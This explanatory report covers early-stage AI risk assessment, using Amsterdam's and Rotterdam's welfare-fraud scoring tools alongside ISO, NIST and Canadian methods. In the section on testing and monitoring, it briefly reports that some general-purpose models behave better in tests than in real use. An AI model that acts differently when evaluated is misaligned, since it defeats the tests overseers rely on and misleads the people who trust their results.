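# Risk assessment at the start of AI projects: methods, gaps and evidence of effect

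## What is an AI risk assessment, and when does a project start?

An AI risk assessment is a structured process that identifies what could go wrong with an AI system, estimates how likely and how serious those problems are, and judges whether the risk is acceptable. Finance, cybersecurity and environmental planning used similar assessments earlier. Canada's federal government requires an assessment for software that helps decide individual cases, the European Union's AI Act includes one, and many companies do them voluntarily. Some reformers want the assessment done at the project outset, meaning before anyone has fixed the main choices of purpose, data, model and budget. Many assessments described as early happen much later than that.

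*Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) divides risk assessment into two steps. Identification finds the hazards, which are conditions that can lead to damage. Analysis estimates how likely and how severe that damage, called harm, would be. In a benefits office, fraud records that over-represent one neighbourhood are a hazard, and the harm occurs when a family loses its rent money because of a mistaken accusation. A mitigation is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. The risk that remains after mitigation is the residual risk, which somebody has to accept or refuse.

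Assessors also have to decide whose harm counts. *AI assurance?* (2023), a British survey of assessment methods by the Ada Lovelace Institute, points out that a technology company may understand risk as a threat to its finances or reputation, while the public thinks of threats to people. An impact assessment is a risk assessment that focuses on effects on people, groups and society. The standard on impact assessment from the standards body ISO (2025) has the same focus. However, the term is used inconsistently. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Impact Assessments for Artificial Intelligence* reserves "impact assessment" for an exercise that weighs benefits alongside dangers, but the Canadian government describes the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* as a "mandatory risk assessment tool".

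### Who checks, and with what power

The organisation that runs a project usually also assesses it, and so decides how much power the assessment has. Microsoft staff fill in an impact template while they are defining a product, and the company does not publish the result. Google hired an outside consultancy, BSR, to assess its celebrity-recognition software. BSR advised restricting the database to people who voluntarily attract media attention, but Google kept control of the product.

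In an ethics review, people outside the team judge a proposed or finished piece of research. The review is a gate if the project cannot get money, data or permission to continue until the review is finished. A committee that only gives advice is much easier to ignore. The Ada Lovelace Institute designed a gate for researchers who want medical images from Britain's National Health Service. The team writes an impact assessment, patients discuss it in a workshop, and a data-access committee reads it before deciding whether to release the images.

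An ethics audit checks an organisation's AI systems or procedures against stated ethical principles or norms, usually once a system is in use. Some auditors test what the software produces, and others check whether the developers followed their own process. A regulator may be able to insist on access, but an independent auditor often cannot. *Impact Matters!* (2026) describes a method in which the auditors need the project owners' agreement before they start, and then ask them for the technical documents.

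The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk AI systems, meaning those in a listed sensitive use, such as hiring or credit, or in a regulated product. The provider, the party that develops the system, must complete the assessment successfully before the system reaches the European market. Irigoyen and colleagues write that it covers, among other things, data quality, transparency, human oversight, robustness and risk mitigation. Failure keeps the product off the market, a power most ethics committees lack. But the assessment requires a nearly finished system, so it cannot happen at the start of a project.

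All these checks draw partly on environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires federal agencies to evaluate how a proposed action would affect the "quality of the human environment" before they take it. Privacy impact assessments applied the same approach to personal data, and the EU's data protection law later made a version compulsory for high-risk processing. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, drew on both traditions in a proposal for the AI Now Institute, a US research group. They wanted public agencies to assess a decision system before acquiring it, publish the assessment, take comments, give outside researchers access, and let people challenge inadequate work. They objected that data protection assessments are not made public and have no built-in outside review. The assessments that followed were often less thorough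 than the proposal. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, for example, describes Canada's version as a checklist.

### A city that ranks benefit claims

Suppose a city plans a tool that ranks benefit claims for fraud checks. A model trained on past investigations scores each claim, and the highest-scoring claims go to investigators. The city is the deployer, the party that uses the system. If its own staff build the model, the city is also the provider.

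Rotterdam ran such a tool from 2017 to 2021. Amsterdam built one called Smart Check and abandoned it in 2023. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that Britain's welfare department is testing a model that picks claims for Universal Credit, a state benefit, for review. The department says that staff will make all the decisions. A month earlier it had told Parliament that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). These statements can both be true, but an assessor would want to know how often a review leads to a fraud investigation.

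Many of the hazards come from the data. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained Rotterdam's model and found 315 inputs, including age, gender and caseworkers' comments on people's physical appearance. Poor Dutch raised a person's score, and language is a close proxy for ethnicity. Amsterdam avoided inputs like these but trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations, so the model could give higher scores to any group that caseworkers had wrongly suspected in the past. The training data was also quite unlike the population the model would score. Lighthouse Reports found that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary practice.

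Weak accuracy is another hazard, and the rarity of fraud makes it worse. Rotterdam's internal evaluation found the model 50% better at predicting fraud than picking people at random. If 3% of claims are fraudulent, roughly the rate that critics of Amsterdam's tool cited, a random check of 1,000 claims would find about 30 frauds. A model 50% better would find 45, and the other 955 people checked would not have committed fraud.

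Staff can add errors of their own. Ugale (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, warns that fraud examiners may rely too heavily on a risk score or fall back on familiar fraud patterns, so their decisions can be wrong even when the model is accurate.

An investigation can harm even an innocent claimant. Amsterdam's investigators can demand bank records, summon people to city hall and visit homes unannounced, and payments may stall in the meantime. In Rotterdam, small mistakes led to benefit cuts, large repayment demands and sometimes the loss of all benefits. One person in Denmark told Amnesty International that living under such scrutiny was like "sitting at the end of the gun", according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. In the worst Dutch case, national authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud over six years, which put families into debt and brought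 down the government in 2021. An algorithm helped select the parents, but how much of the damage it caused is unclear.

The people affected are mainly claimants and their children. Rotterdam's model gave higher scores to parents, women, young people and people short of money. Caseworkers are also affected because they must act on the scores, as are taxpayers because they pay for both missed fraud and wasted checks. Officials cannot rely on their own guesses about what claimants think. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* summarises a study in which people who did not receive benefits overestimated how much recipients trust AI in welfare decisions, even when the researchers paid them for realistic answers.

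### Which choices harden, and when

*The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) divides an AI project into nine stages. The first is the "value proposition", where an organisation asks whether AI would bring a net benefit over its current way of working. None of the stages covers funding, although a signed contract can bind a city as firmly as any technical choice. The table below merges some of the stages, adds one for funding, and applies them to the benefits tool.

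| Stage | What the city decides | What is hard to reverse afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Which problem to solve, and whether to use AI | The aim of catching fraud, as opposed to, say, finding people who miss out on benefits |
| Funding | Budget, staff, supplier | Money spent, and contract terms on access to the model |
| Data | Which records and labels to use | Gaps and old prejudices in the records, which later adjustments correct only in part |
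| Design or training | Inputs, type of model, definition of fairness | The yardstick for every later test; retraining is possible but costs time |
| Testing | Which groups to compare, and what counts as a pass | Officials' public confidence in a model that passed |
| Deployment | Score threshold, staff instructions, appeals | Investigations opened and payments stopped |
| Monitoring | What to record, and who may switch the tool off | Harms that nobody recorded |

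In the earliest stages a team has done little or no technical work, *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) observes, yet its decisions affect the ethics of everything that follows. Amsterdam's definition of fairness is a good example. The city compared how many people in each group the model wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group:

false positive share = wrongly flagged people ÷ everyone in the group

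In the first version of Smart Check this came to 17.68% for non-Dutch applicants and 13.70% for Dutch ones, so the model looked biased against foreigners. Lighthouse Reports also worked out the false discovery rate:

false discovery rate = wrongly flagged people ÷ all flagged people in the group

That was 33.33% for non-Dutch applicants and 39.60% for Dutch ones, so by this measure the same model was harder on the Dutch. The city had a decent reason for choosing the other measure, since it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. But when it adjusted the training data to meet that measure, the gap on this one grew. If groups differ in how often their claims deserve a check, tuning can't remove every such gap. Someone has to choose which gaps to accept, and that is easier to do openly before there is a model to defend.

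Most available tools are meant for use after these decisions have been made. Kuehnert and colleagues reviewed 226 tools for responsible AI and found that the creators of only 82 had reported checking whether the tool was usable or effective, even when a hypothetical case study counted as a check. Of those 82, 59.8% address statistical modelling and 17.1% address the value proposition. Only one helps affected communities take part in judging whether a system is worth having.

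### "Before deployment" is not the outset

Under the Treasury Board of Canada's guidance, updated in May 2026, departments should complete the assessment questionnaire twice. They first complete it at the beginning of the design phase, when the answers determine which safeguards and consultations the project needs. They complete it again before production to confirm that the answers match the system they built. Lawyers are involved earlier, at the concept stage. However, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires only the final assessment results "prior to the production" of a system. A department could therefore satisfy that clause by first opening the questionnaire a week before launch, even though this would go against the guidance.

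Common terms don't clearly distinguish an assessment at the start of a project from one just before launch. The Bipartisan Policy Center uses "ex ante" for any assessment that precedes the activity in question, which could mean at the first planning meeting or the day before launch. The Ada Lovelace Institute places assessments "in the early stages of a system's development before it is in use", but a system can remain out of use for years after those early stages.

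Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, an AI tool for detecting welfare fraud, in 2019, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). City staff first presented it to the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, in autumn 2021. The council's comments led the city to drop some inputs, including age. In March 2022, about three years into the project, the council asked the city to abandon it altogether, arguing that there was too little fraud to justify such a tool. The first bias test came two months later, and a live pilot followed in 2023. All of this consultation and testing took place before deployment, but none of it at the outset. Asking sooner might not have produced agreement, and the pilot's manager doubted that the council would ever have backed the plan, but the city would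 have raised the question when it was still easy to stop.

When a project starts also depends on whose project it is. If the city buys its tool, its project is still at an early stage just before it signs the contract, but the supplier has already chosen the data and trained the model. Reisman and colleagues place their review at that point so that the agency can still negotiate or decline to buy. They also saw that a rule covering only purchases misses donated tools. Palantir gave New Orleans police its analytics platform for free, which made it less visible to the city council. For the largest general-purpose models, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) puts most of the risk management work in a planning phase before the final training run. Developers also allocate resources for training during that phase, so an assessment at the end of it is no longer at the start of the project.

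### Four outcomes

A claim that assessment "works" could mean that an assessment was done, that it found real risks, that the project changed, or that harm fell. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the next, and in the case of Smart Check, some were true without the others.

The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists the assessments Amsterdam did, including a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an AI impact assessment. The city's bias test found that the first model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. According to the register entry, the corrected model treated groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost every sensitive characteristic. But in the pilot the bias came back in the opposite direction, and women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged.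 The model also wrongly flagged parents more often, and the city had never checked how it treated them.

The city removed inputs from the model and reweighted the data. In November 2023, after the model had processed nearly 1,600 applications, the city stopped the pilot because the live results were poor. The earlier assessments had encouraged the city to go ahead.

It is harder to tell whether harm fell. Claimants no longer face the model's errors, but the city went back to using caseworkers. Its own analysis had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on this bias but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

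## Why assess before building, and what is the case against?

Amsterdam's Participation Council asked the city to abandon Smart Check about three years into the project. People who favour early assessment want a team to face that question before it has built anything. Their argument has four premises:

1. Choices about purpose, data and design are cheap to change at the outset and expensive to change later.
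2. The organisation can still stop, because it has not yet spent much money or made public promises.
3. Funders and managers still have leverage, because the team needs their approval or their money.
4. Assessors can spot at least some serious flaws that early.

If all four premises are true, assessing risk at the start of a project prevents harm more cheaply than assessing a finished system. Advocates often leave the last premise unstated, but cheap changes don't help a team that doesn't know what to change.

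Stopping a project is the only remedy for some flaws. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that when the risks are too great, a team's options should include not developing or deploying the system. Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, explains why stopping gets harder over time. The benefits of a new technology tend to be concrete, immediate and limited to particular people, while the harms tend to be delayed and spread across many. As use grows, more people have a stake in keeping the technology. Amsterdam showed that a late stop is still possible, but it came after four years of work. Funders also lose leverage over time, since they can refuse a grant more easily than they can recover one that a team has spent.

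### Do late changes really cost more?

Software engineers have long taught that a defect becomes far more expensive to fix the longer it stays in a program. The first item in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (Boehm and Basili, 2001) is that fixing a problem after delivery is "often 100 times more expensive" than fixing it during requirements and design. *An Ounce of Prevention* (McConnell, 2001) cites a range of 50 to 200 times for mistakes in the requirements, the document that sets out what the software must do. Late fixes cost more because changing one sentence in that document can mean changing hundreds of lines of code, along with its tests and instructions.

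The steepest estimates of how much more it costs to fix errors late come from aerospace. *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues, 2004) estimated that, compared with fixing a requirements error in the requirements phase, fixing it costs 3–8 times as much in design, 7–16 times during building, 21–78 times during integration and testing, and from 29 to more than 1,500 times in operation. These estimates are for projects like a large spacecraft or a military aircraft, where a late fix may involve hardware as well as code.

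In 2001 Boehm and Basili added the word "often" to an earlier version of the claim, because the ratio for small, noncritical systems was closer to 5 to 1. Good design could also lower the ratio for large systems by confining most fixes to small, separate parts of the program.

Menzies, Nichols and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016) and found it weak. They traced nearly every citation to a 1981 textbook by Boehm or to related work, and the effect itself dated from a 1976 report, when programmers still used punch cards. Of the nine supporting entries in a table in the aerospace paper, only one rested on real data from multiple projects, and four were fictitious examples. In Never Work in Theory's *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2021), a reviewer checked four undergraduate textbooks and found that all of them still taught that costs rise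 exponentially.

Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged their working time to the minute and recorded the phases in which each defect arose and was removed. The researchers divided the time spent on each removal task by the number of defects it dealt with. They then compared defects that arose in the same phase to see whether those removed later took longer. They counted a difference only if it was statistically significant and more than trivially small.

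They found almost no such differences. A typical requirements error took 13 minutes to resolve in the first review and 24 minutes in system testing, but the times varied so much that the gap could have been due to chance. The one clear increase was for planning errors that survived until developers tested individual units of code, which took 24 minutes to resolve instead of 8. Even among the slowest fixes, they found nothing close to a hundredfold increase.

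The study has large gaps, most of which its authors point out. The median project lasted 61 days and had a team of six. Every team used the Team Software Process, a method with frequent reviews and careful record-keeping, and two of the four authors worked for the institute that developed it. This discipline may itself keep late fixes easy. The researchers did not separate serious defects from minor ones, and they had no data from after delivery, where the classic claim is strongest. They concluded that the effect is not universal but may persist in very large or complex systems.

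Neither side of this dispute measured what it costs to change an AI system's purpose or training data. A developer could delete age from Smart Check's inputs in minutes, but the city would then have to retrain the model, test it again and perhaps consult claimants again. If the flaw is the decision to look for fraud at all, no change to the code will fix it. And if the tool has already sent investigators to the wrong homes, developers' time logs won't record the harm to the people investigated. It is therefore plausible that later changes cost more when contracts, data and public promises depend on the original choice, but the hundredfold figure is poor evidence for this.

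### The Collingridge dilemma

The main objection to early assessment concerns the fourth premise. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in 1980 that society struggles to control a technology at any stage, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes his argument that early in a technology's life, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it, but by the time those consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

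Smart Check faced both problems. In 2019 nobody could have measured how the model would treat women, because it did not yet exist. The reversed bias came to light only in the pilot, and by then the city had a finished product and a public commitment to defend.

Governments face the same problem on a larger scale. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call it the "evidence dilemma", in which early action can lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. Slow lawmaking makes the dilemma worse. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes a "pacing problem", meaning that legal institutions cannot keep up with technological change.

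How serious the dilemma is depends partly on why the knowledge is missing. According to *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026), Collingridge identified a problem of timing but did not explain its cause. The paper's explanation is that no single person holds all the knowledge needed to act. If so, an early assessment can collect some of it. In 2019, for example, benefit recipients could have told Amsterdam what an unannounced home visit is like, though not the model's error rates, which did not exist yet.

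It also depends on whether the technology could cause harm in familiar ways. Parson points out that a new technology can carry old risks. If a new factory process emits a known pollutant, regulators can predict much of the damage even if the process itself is hard to understand. They have had more trouble with newly discovered mechanisms, such as the destruction of the ozone layer by chemicals once thought harmless, and with technologies whose effects depend on how people use them. Parson puts artificial intelligence among the loosely defined technologies that are hardest to manage. But a tool that ranks benefit claims has one narrow use, and after Rotterdam any city could list many of the ways it might go wrong. The developer of a general-purpose model has a much harder task, because millions of people will use it in ways the developer never considered.

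The other half of the dilemma also has exceptions. Parson writes that regulators let millions of polluting cars onto the roads before they began to clean them up, but eventually brought the pollution largely under control. Regulating this late is tolerable only if the damage in the meantime is not sudden or irreversible.

Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless, and most of his remedies do not depend on predicting the future. Genus and Stirling explain that he advised decision-makers to keep several options open, prefer choices with low fixed costs, and favour technologies whose mistakes people can find quickly and correct cheaply. He also wanted scrutiny to continue after a technology was in use.

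This can make an early assessment useful even when foresight is poor. Besides asking what will go wrong, the city can ask how hard it would be to back out. It can check whether the contract lets it leave after a year, whether caseworkers could go back to the old procedure, and who has the authority to switch the model off. It can find all of this out before anyone trains a model. But a supplier may charge more for a short contract, and small reversible steps can be too slow when a problem is urgent, a difficulty Genus and Stirling raise about climate change. They also fault Collingridge for not saying how to work out in advance who will be affected, which any early assessor has to do.

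### Assessing more than once

The usual response to the dilemma is to assess early and again as evidence arrives. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes several possible triggers for a new round: a stage of the project, a fixed interval such as a year, or a significant change to the system. Teams find it hard to judge whether a change is significant, so many methods also set a fixed date.

Repeating an assessment helps only if somebody acts on partial evidence. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns that regulators who wait for full proof may get it only after intervention has become more expensive or less effective. The paper suggests, for example, that policymakers might tighten safety standards in response to interim results from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, before the final report is ready. Some of those results will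 be false alarms, and developers will have spent money responding to them.

Each round of assessment also takes staff time, and a team that expects its instructions to change has to keep its design easy to alter. Someone must also update the rules as the evidence changes. Parson favours giving technically competent bodies more authority to do this, and accepts that it would shift some power away from elected decision-makers. He also observes that environmental impact assessments have rarely guided decisions in the way their founders hoped, and that many have become mere procedure. Repeating an assessment therefore does not guarantee that an organisation learns more.

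An early assessment can do damage if people mistake it for approval. It is safer when it records what the team does not yet know and what later result would make the team stop.

### The case for testing, monitoring and liability instead

Critics of early assessment can care about harm and still argue that an organisation with limited money should spend it where the evidence is best. A workshop in 2019 would have given Amsterdam a list of guesses about Smart Check, while the later bias test and pilot gave it measured error rates. Many projects also end early for ordinary reasons, and time spent assessing them is largely wasted.

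Monitoring also finds harms that appear only in use. Liability, a legal duty to pay for the damage one causes, does not require a regulator to predict anything. A developer who expects to pay has a reason to look for flaws and usually knows the system better than any outsider. Developers of harmless systems would have no paperwork to complete.

These are good arguments for spending heavily on later checks, but each of those checks has weaknesses too. The CADE Project's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities and uneven risk management* says that evaluations before deployment do not always predict how a system behaves in the real world. Some general-purpose models also change their behaviour to suit the context, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, so a model may behave better in a test than in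 use. Even a good test of a model can miss harm done by the organisation around it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* argues that model evaluations alone cannot prevent harm, and that assessors also have to study the technical and organisational setting. In a benefits office, that would include what caseworkers do with a high score.

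Monitoring finds a harm after someone has suffered it, and only if the organisation recorded the right things. Liability works only if victims know what happened to them. A claimant whose payments stop may never learn that a model ranked her claim, and would find it even harder to prove that the model was at fault. The threat of a lawsuit also does little to deter a company that could not pay for the damage.

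Organisations can use several kinds of check. Boehm and Basili report that peer review, in which colleagues read one another's work, catches a median of about 60% of software defects, and that reviews, analysis tools and tests catch different classes of defect. But they ask whether a company that buys several methods is paying to remove the same defects three times. An early assessment is most valuable when it finds problems that a late test would miss, such as claimants rejecting the system's purpose.

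### When does the early step pay for itself?

An invented example shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose the city is certain to run a late test of its benefits tool, and is deciding whether to add an assessment at the outset. The costs are in arbitrary units:

| Item | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Early assessment | 1 |
| Late test | 3 |
| Fixing a flaw early | 2 |
| Fixing a flaw late | 20 |
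| A flaw that both checks miss | 100 |
| Share of flaws the early assessment catches | 40% |
| Share of remaining flaws the late test catches | 90% |
| False alarms in the early assessment | 20% of sound projects, costing 2 each |

Let p be the chance that the project has a serious flaw. With only a late test, the city pays 3 for the test. If there is a flaw, it has a 90% chance of paying 20 for a late fix and a 10% chance of suffering a loss of 100:

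late test only = 3 + p × (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 100) = 3 + 28p

With both checks, the city pays 4 at the start. If there is a flaw, it has a 40% chance of fixing it early for 2. Otherwise the flaw goes on to the late test, where it costs 28 on average, as before. If there is no flaw, the city has a 20% chance of spending 2 on a false alarm:

both = 4 + p × (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 28) + (1 − p) × 0.2 × 2 = 4.4 + 17.2p

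The two totals are equal when 10.8p = 1.4, which makes p about 13%. The early step raises the expected cost from 4.4 to about 5.3 for a routine project with a 5% chance of a serious flaw, but lowers it from 11.4 to about 9.6 for a risky project with a 30% chance. On these numbers, the city should begin with a quick look at which projects are risky, rather than assess every project equally hard.

The threshold moves a good deal when one assumption changes and the rest stay the same:

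| Changed assumption | The early step pays once p exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| The early assessment catches 20% of flaws | 25% |
| A late fix costs 10, five times an early one | 19% |
| A late fix costs 2, the same as an early one | 32% |
| The late test catches 60% of flaws | 7% |
| The early assessment catches only flaws that the late test would also catch | 18% |
| A false alarm costs 20, because it delays or kills a good project | 35% |

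Even if late fixes cost no more than early ones, as the study of 171 projects might suggest, assessing before building can still be worthwhile because it gives the city a second chance to catch a flaw before it reaches claimants. It is most useful when assessors can foresee flaws that later tests would miss.

The model treats p as known, although estimating p is part of what an assessment is for. It gives every missed flaw the same cost, whereas a real one might cause a few needless letters or ruin thousands of families. It also adds up costs that fall on different people. If a missed flaw costs claimants 80 and the city 20, a city that counts only its own losses will calculate a threshold of 18% instead of 13%.

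The model also assumes that the city fixes every flaw it finds. If managers ignore half of the genuine warnings, an assessment that catches 40% of flaws leads to fixes for only 20%, and the threshold rises to 25%. The model leaves out the option to cancel the project, which may be the most valuable result of an early assessment when the project's purpose is wrong.

Finally, it leaves out the possibility that an early assessment could make the late test better or worse. If someone in Amsterdam had listed parents as a group at risk in 2019, the testers might have checked how Smart Check treated them. But a team that believes it dealt with the risks at the start may test less carefully at the end.

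## What methods and standards can a project use?

A city that decides to assess its benefits tool at the outset has to choose a method. International standards describe how an organisation should arrange the work. Questionnaires turn answers into a score, engineering methods trace how a particular failure leads to harm, and rights-based methods assess whether the city has a good enough reason to interfere in people's lives. Little evidence shows which works best. Irigoyen and colleagues find that approaches to AI risk assessment are often theoretical or confined to one field, and lack thorough testing across different kinds of organisation. The city therefore has to choose mainly on how each method works.

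### Three standards from ISO and IEC

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish three standards that bear on AI risk. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing risk within such a system. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on assessing AI's effects on people and society.

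The last of these is closest to the city's problem. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025) covers the whole process, and ISO/IEC's final draft (2025), from four months earlier, explains the opening steps in detail. For the benefits tool, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The city decides which systems need an assessment. It can run a short version first and keep the full one for high-risk systems, but it should write down what it means by "high-risk".
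2. It sets the scope. It might assess the ranking model alone, or include the letters, interviews and home visits that follow a high score.
3. It assigns responsibilities, including who provides staff, who talks to affected groups and who approves the result.
4. It sets a scale for judging impacts and a threshold for sensitive uses, meaning those that could do people significant harm.
5. It describes the tool's purpose, data, model and place of use, and names the people it affects.
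6. It lists benefits and harms, including harms from failures and from foreseeable misuse, such as a caseworker treating a high score as proof of fraud.
7. It chooses measures to reduce the harms, records the results and submits them for approval.
8. It monitors the tool and considers a new assessment when something changes. If the city wants to add housing records to the inputs, it should reassess before adding them.

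The city has to supply nearly all the substance itself, including the threshold for a severe impact and the scope of the assessment. A narrow scope could leave out the home visits, where much of the harm happens. The draft also lets each organisation decide when to assess, although ISO recommends starting at design and continuing after release. Claimants' advocates who want to check the city's work against the 39-page standard have to pay 181 Swiss francs for it.

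ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO/IEC, 2023) is stricter about procedure. It requires an organisation to set criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. The organisation must then identify risks, estimate their consequences and, where applicable, their likelihood, and compare the results with the criteria. It must also assess impacts on individuals and societies, and "consider" the findings in its risk assessment. Designated managers approve the plan for treating the risks and accept any residual risk.

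The clauses on risk in ISO/IEC 42001 set no limit of their own, so the city might decide to tolerate two needless investigations for every fraud it finds, or twenty. The managers who accept the residual risk are not the people who would bear it. The standard also requires a process that can produce "consistent, valid and comparable results" when repeated, but the organisation has to design the scale that would make this possible. Organisations can be certified under the standard, as Irigoyen and colleagues note, but a certificate covers the management system and would not show that the benefits model treats claimants fairly.

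ISO/IEC 23894 supplies some of the procedure. According to the AI Standards Hub, it follows the clause structure of ISO 31000, a general risk management standard, and adds advice about AI where needed. Users set the context and criteria, identify, analyse and evaluate risks, treat them, and keep monitoring. iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024) lists annexes on common sources of AI risk and on which activities belong at each stage of a system's life. The annexes could help the city avoid overlooking a familiar hazard, but the city would still have to judge how much each hazard matters.

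### The NIST framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a free alternative in January 2023. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) organises risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Users may pick the actions that suit them rather than treat them as a checklist.

Govern covers the organisation as a whole. The city would assign responsibility for AI risks, train its staff, list the systems it runs and plan how to retire them. Most users would then start on Map, which deals with a particular system. The city would record the tool's purpose, the people it affects, its expected benefits and its drawbacks, including those that can't be expressed in money. It would also estimate the likelihood and size of each impact, using evidence such as public reports of past incidents. Before collecting any data, it could study Rotterdam's and Amsterdam's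 experience for this purpose.

Map ends with an initial "go/no-go decision" about whether to design, develop or deploy the system, so it is the part of the framework best suited to the start of a project. Measure mostly comes later, because it involves testing the system for accuracy, fairness, security and other qualities. Under Measure, the city would involve assessors who had not built the model, give claimants a way to appeal, and write down which risks it could not measure. Under Manage, it would decide again whether to proceed, compare the tool with alternatives that don't use AI, and give someone the authority to switch it off.

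NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", or how much risk is acceptable, and tells organisations to define a reasonable level where no rule exists. Development should stop if the risks are unacceptable, but the organisation usually decides whether they are. There is also no consensus on reliable ways to measure risk, and a measurement early in a project may differ from a later one.

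NIST also points out the lack of a human baseline, which a tool that replaces or supports human judgement needs for comparison. Before building anything, the city could measure how often its caseworkers already open needless investigations, and against whom. Amsterdam's analysis of its own caseworkers showed that the existing process had biases too. Without a baseline, a city can't tell whether a model with a 10% error rate would be an improvement.

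Organisations can use the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 together. NIST has published a table that matches the items in its framework to clauses in the ISO standard. For example, the item on deciding how much risk management is needed matches the clauses on risk criteria, assessment and treatment. The city could therefore use one set of records for both. Both documents leave the organisation to set the missing threshold.

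The framework is changing. The online edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) notes that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Version 1.0 has a whole category on diversity and inclusion in the workforce, so NIST would have to change more than a few words. The instruction does not mention the separate item on testing for fairness and bias, which matters more for a benefits tool. NIST also released a concept note on AI in critical infrastructure in April 2026, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

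On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, called "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0", where SI stands for super intelligence. The emblem on the announcement still shows the names of the four functions, so a city that starts with version 1.0 may be able to keep much of its work, but it should check the final text.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Unlike the standards, Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment has fixed questions, fixed weights and a calculated result. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's current version, dated May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk questions are worth up to 169 points, including 55 for questions about data and 52 for questions about impacts on people and the environment. The rest are for questions about the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. The mitigation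 questions are worth up to 77 points.

The calculation has two steps:

raw score (%) = risk points ÷ 169 × 100

current score = 0.85 × raw score, if the mitigation points reach at least 80% of 77; otherwise current score = raw score

A current score of up to 25% puts a project at Level I, 26–50% at Level II, 51–75% at Level III and 76–100% at Level IV. The level determines which safeguards the department needs, such as the type of peer review and how far a human must take part in decisions. Two tools with nearly the same risks can end up on different sides of a boundary:

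| Raw score | Mitigation reaches 80%? | Current score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 60% | III |
| 60% | Yes | 51% | III |
| 58% | No | 58% | III |
| 58% | Yes | 49.3% | II |

Strong mitigation lightens the second tool's requirements but leaves the first tool's unchanged. The mitigation score also has a strict threshold, so a department with 61 points gets no reduction while one with 62 gets the full 15%. Any system of levels has such boundaries, and a department that knows the formula can work out which extra safeguard would move it past one. This could encourage departments to add real safeguards, or ones that only improve their score.

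Adding up points across areas causes a deeper problem, because low scores for data or technology can offset a grave effect on people's lives. A system that scored the maximum 52 points for impact and nothing anywhere else would have a raw score of 52 ÷ 169, or about 31%, which is Level II, "moderate impact". No real system is likely to have that profile.

The instructions can also make early scores too low, because departments that don't know an answer must select the option with the lowest score. At the beginning of the design phase, the city might not know much about its data. The finished benefits tool might score 60% in every area, which would make it Level III. If the city could not yet answer any of the data questions, and the lowest option for each were worth zero, the tool would lose 33 points. Its score would fall to about 40%, and the project would start at Level II. The second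 assessment, before production, should correct this, but by then the city would have planned its consultations and safeguards for a less risky system.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives a raw score of 30 points, a mitigation score of 29 and a low impact level (Level I) to a system that helps prioritise claims. At Level I, the directive requires no peer review and no notice to clients. A tool that picked people for fraud checks would probably score higher, because the answers about rights and economic interests would be different.

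The weights can also change. World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that Canada has revised its criteria and scoring over time, and that the team in charge calls the tool a work in progress. Irigoyen and colleagues describe a version with 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, so scores from that version may not be comparable with current ones.

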